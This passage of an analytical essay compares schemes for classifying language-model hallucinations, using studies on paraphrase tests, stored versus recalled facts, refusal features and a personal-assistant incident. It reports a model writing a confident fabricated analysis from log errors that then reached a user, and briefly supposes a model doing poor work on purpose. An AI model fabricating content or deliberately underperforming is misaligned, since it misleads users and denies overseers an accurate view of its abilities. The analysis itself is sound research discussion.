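Kim and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and other short factual questions. With ten variants of each question, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent were expressed uncertainty. When they invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent, expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent, and semantic illusions hardly changed.

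Most of the apparent confabulations therefore occurred on questions where the model would admit doubt if given the option. One admission in any attempt is enough to change the label, so the models may still have answered confidently most of the time. The shift also shows that the labels don't identify causes cleanly. If a model never learned a fact, inviting it to admit ignorance can move the error from one class to another even though the model still lacks the fact.

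#### Why the confabulation rate is an upper bound

A question counts as a confabulation only if every attempt at it fails. If a new paraphrase gets a right answer, the question becomes a semantic illusion, and later failures can't reverse that. The measured confabulation rate can therefore fall but not rise as testers add paraphrases, so Kim and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the share of errors where the knowledge is out of reach. In practice, the labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

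It isn't an upper bound on missing knowledge, however, because a model may hit the right answer by luck. Suppose another village's library opened in 1907. Model A has learned nothing about that village and guesses among the ten years from 1903 to 1912 with equal probability. If its first answer is wrong, ten more attempts will include 1907 about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the error will then be classified as a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't make the right answer more likely on average, which rules out hints but not luck. For the typical semantic illusion, Llama answered only 13 percent of variants correctly and Gemma 17 percent, so some of those correct answers could well be lucky guesses. Requiring six right answers out of six, as Simhi and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem but leaves some questions without a label.

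#### Which errors existing methods can fix

Kim and colleagues then evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they detected but only about 4 percent of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the confabulations, though they too corrected semantic illusions more often.

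The detectors also responded most strongly to answers that weren't hallucinations by this definition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty-based ones gave average scores of 0.61 to expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. When the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained. A developer who tests such a detector on a mixture of errors could overrate it, because much of its success comes from flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

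Kim and colleagues argue that the gap in correction isn't circular, since the methods used only the original question and the gap also appears in methods that never paraphrase. This answers only part of the worry, because a semantic illusion is by definition an error on a question the model sometimes answers correctly. Any method that changes the output is therefore more likely to correct it than the other kind of error. The gap is a good guide to which repair to try, but weaker evidence that the two labels correspond to different causes.

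### Stored facts that questions don't reach

A model may still store a fact even if it fails every rewording of the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by recreating the conditions under which a model probably learned the fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. Each model also answered four ordinary questions about the fact without the passage, two of them reversed. For example, the reverse of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

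Each model answered every question eight times. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the passage. It counts as known only if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the main comparison, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but when they didn't write out reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly 26 to 34 percent. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. Missing facts were a much bigger problem in smaller models. The smallest version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, and the largest failed to encode 23 percent.

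These results change the explanation for why models make more errors on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. It could recall 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the rare pages and 84.6 percent of those from the popular ones. For this model, rarity mostly made facts harder to recall rather than preventing them from being encoded. This is compatible with the statistical argument that models must make up some arbitrary facts, because a Wikipedia fact is likely to appear in the training text, while a stranger's birthday may not.

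Missing knowledge also now seems a less likely reason for a model's failure to recall the reversed fact. The models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but generally not when they had to pick it from a list.

The test with the passage could overstate what a model stores, because about a hundred words of context may help the model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the effect of reasoning suggests that the test measures more than guessing. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, but no more than 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded. The study may overstate recall failures, though, because missing a single reversed question is enough to count as a failure.

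Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. Those comparisons measure average accuracy, which may stay the same if a paraphrase corrects the answer to one question and causes an error on another. The rewording test counts only the corrections, so the two results can both be true.

Smaller hints can also bring out a stored answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of errors across 16 models and seven languages. The paper compares these errors to a person's struggle to find a word whose meaning they have in mind. But the first token also reveals part of the answer. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia may guess it from "Can" without having been close to remembering it.

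A tester should check the marking before attributing an error to storage or recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that an exact-match program marked right for a base model and wrong for a further-trained version. In 77.3 percent of these cases, the apparent loss of knowledge was a mismatch in format or length. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90 percent of the answers. Simhi and colleagues had a similar problem in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and removed 10 to 45 percent of their apparent errors as a precaution.

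### Evidence from inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show why a model that lacks a fact answers instead of abstaining. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in Google's Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into simpler components called features. Some features were active when the prompt named a film, city, song or athlete the model recognised, and others were active when the model didn't recognise the name.

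When the researchers artificially strengthened a feature for unrecognised names, the chat model refused questions about famous ones. Strengthening a feature for recognised names made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to have built refusal on an existing ability.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered because the familiar name suppressed the refusal features. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the model declined because those features stayed active. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

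The same mechanism can fail without any tampering. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. The model declined when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

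If this account is right, the model doesn't retrieve the fact, and the check that should stop it from answering also fails, much as Hirstein said of confabulation. The account also predicts that invented details will be more common for names that are familiar but poorly documented than for completely unfamiliar ones. It doesn't settle whether the model lacked a suitable title or failed to recall one it had stored, so the same internal mechanism may fit more than one behaviour-based label. The evidence is also limited to a few models, and the Anthropic researchers say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

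### Errors that resist these labels

*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* treats hallucinations as a third kind of error, neither systematic nor random, but gives no data to support this. It recommends checking whether invented findings in medical records vary with the wording of the prompt, the length of the record or the type of concept. If they do, they follow a pattern and may share a cause; if not, they look more like the random errors the paper describes. Either result would place that system's hallucinations in one of the two classes from which the paper excludes them.

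Errors whose cause lies outside the model are harder to classify. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 hidden failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs, which uses language models to carry out about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the logging code saved the error messages where the next step expected summaries of notes. The model at that step, which had been instructed to find themes across the summaries, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system then sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest. Changing where the program sent its log messages was enough to stop this sequence of errors.

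The model in this incident had the wrong input; it wasn't missing a fact that someone could have taught it. Rewording the request probably wouldn't have helped while the error messages remained, so the rewording test would tend to label the invention a confabulation and point to retraining or outside knowledge as the remedy. Neither would have fixed the logging code. Reason described a similar pattern in industrial accidents, where an operator's action combines with faults that designers and managers introduced long before.

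Wu overstates the case by adding that the model behaved exactly as trained in all four incidents of fabrication. In one of the four, the call to the model had failed, and a fallback script presented leftover headings as a review. And even if a model did what its training prepared it for, different training might have led it to report that its input consisted of error messages. The study covers one system, and its owner classified the incidents together with an AI assistant, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

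Reason distinguished errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from the rules. If a model did poor work on purpose, that would count as a violation, although someone who saw only its answers might mistake them for errors.

### Choosing a scheme for a purpose

Since none of these schemes handles every case, the choice between them depends on what the labels are for.

| Purpose | By symptom | By stability | By cause |
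|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Works if the checker has a source or reference answer | Works without the right answer, but misses stable errors | Usually needs the right answer first, though internal signals may help |
| Repair | Shows what to correct in the text | Shows whether asking again might help | Shows whether to change the prompt, the input, the documents or the training |
| Prediction | Predicts little beyond the usual mix of errors | Predicts the next answer to the same question | Can predict errors on other questions and tasks |
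| Explanation | Explains almost nothing | Rules out some explanations | Offers an explanation that needs its own evidence |

The tests of cause are of limited use for detecting errors. Simhi, Kim, Calderon and their colleagues all needed the right answer before they could label an error, and users usually don't have it. Without a reference answer, it is better to check whether the model's answer is stable. Internal signals could eventually catch some of the stable errors that this check misses. Among the uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested, those that used the network's internal activity detected confabulations best, but most users of commercial models can't see that activity.

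The cause of an error matters most when a developer tries to fix it, because a wrong label wastes money. The developer can begin with the cheapest checks: whether the marking is right, whether the model received the correct input, and how often about ten paraphrases of the question produce the right answer. If they do so regularly, a better prompt may be enough. If they don't, letting the model reason first, or giving it the passage where the fact originally appeared, can show whether the fact is stored. New documents or further training are worth paying for only after these checks. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of fully profiling one leading model on their benchmark at about $500, which is affordable for a company choosing a model but not for someone checking one answer.

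Knowing the cause of an error helps predict errors on other questions. If a model stores facts but has trouble recalling them, it should do worse on reversed questions and improve when it reasons first. If it has a false belief about a library's opening date, it should get the centenary wrong by the same number of years. If it misjudges when to refuse, it should invent facts about names it only half recognizes. But a rule can predict errors even if nobody knows the cause, as with Model A's library dates.

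Explaining an error requires the most evidence. "Lacks knowledge" can be little more than a summary of wrong answers unless an intervention supports it, such as supplying the missing passage, changing a feature inside the network or planting a fact in training. Model B may answer 1921 because it has stored a falsehood and applies it badly, or because it is guessing and happens to produce the same date every time. Retraining the model without any of the pages that give 1921 would probably show which, but it would be too expensive to justify for one date.
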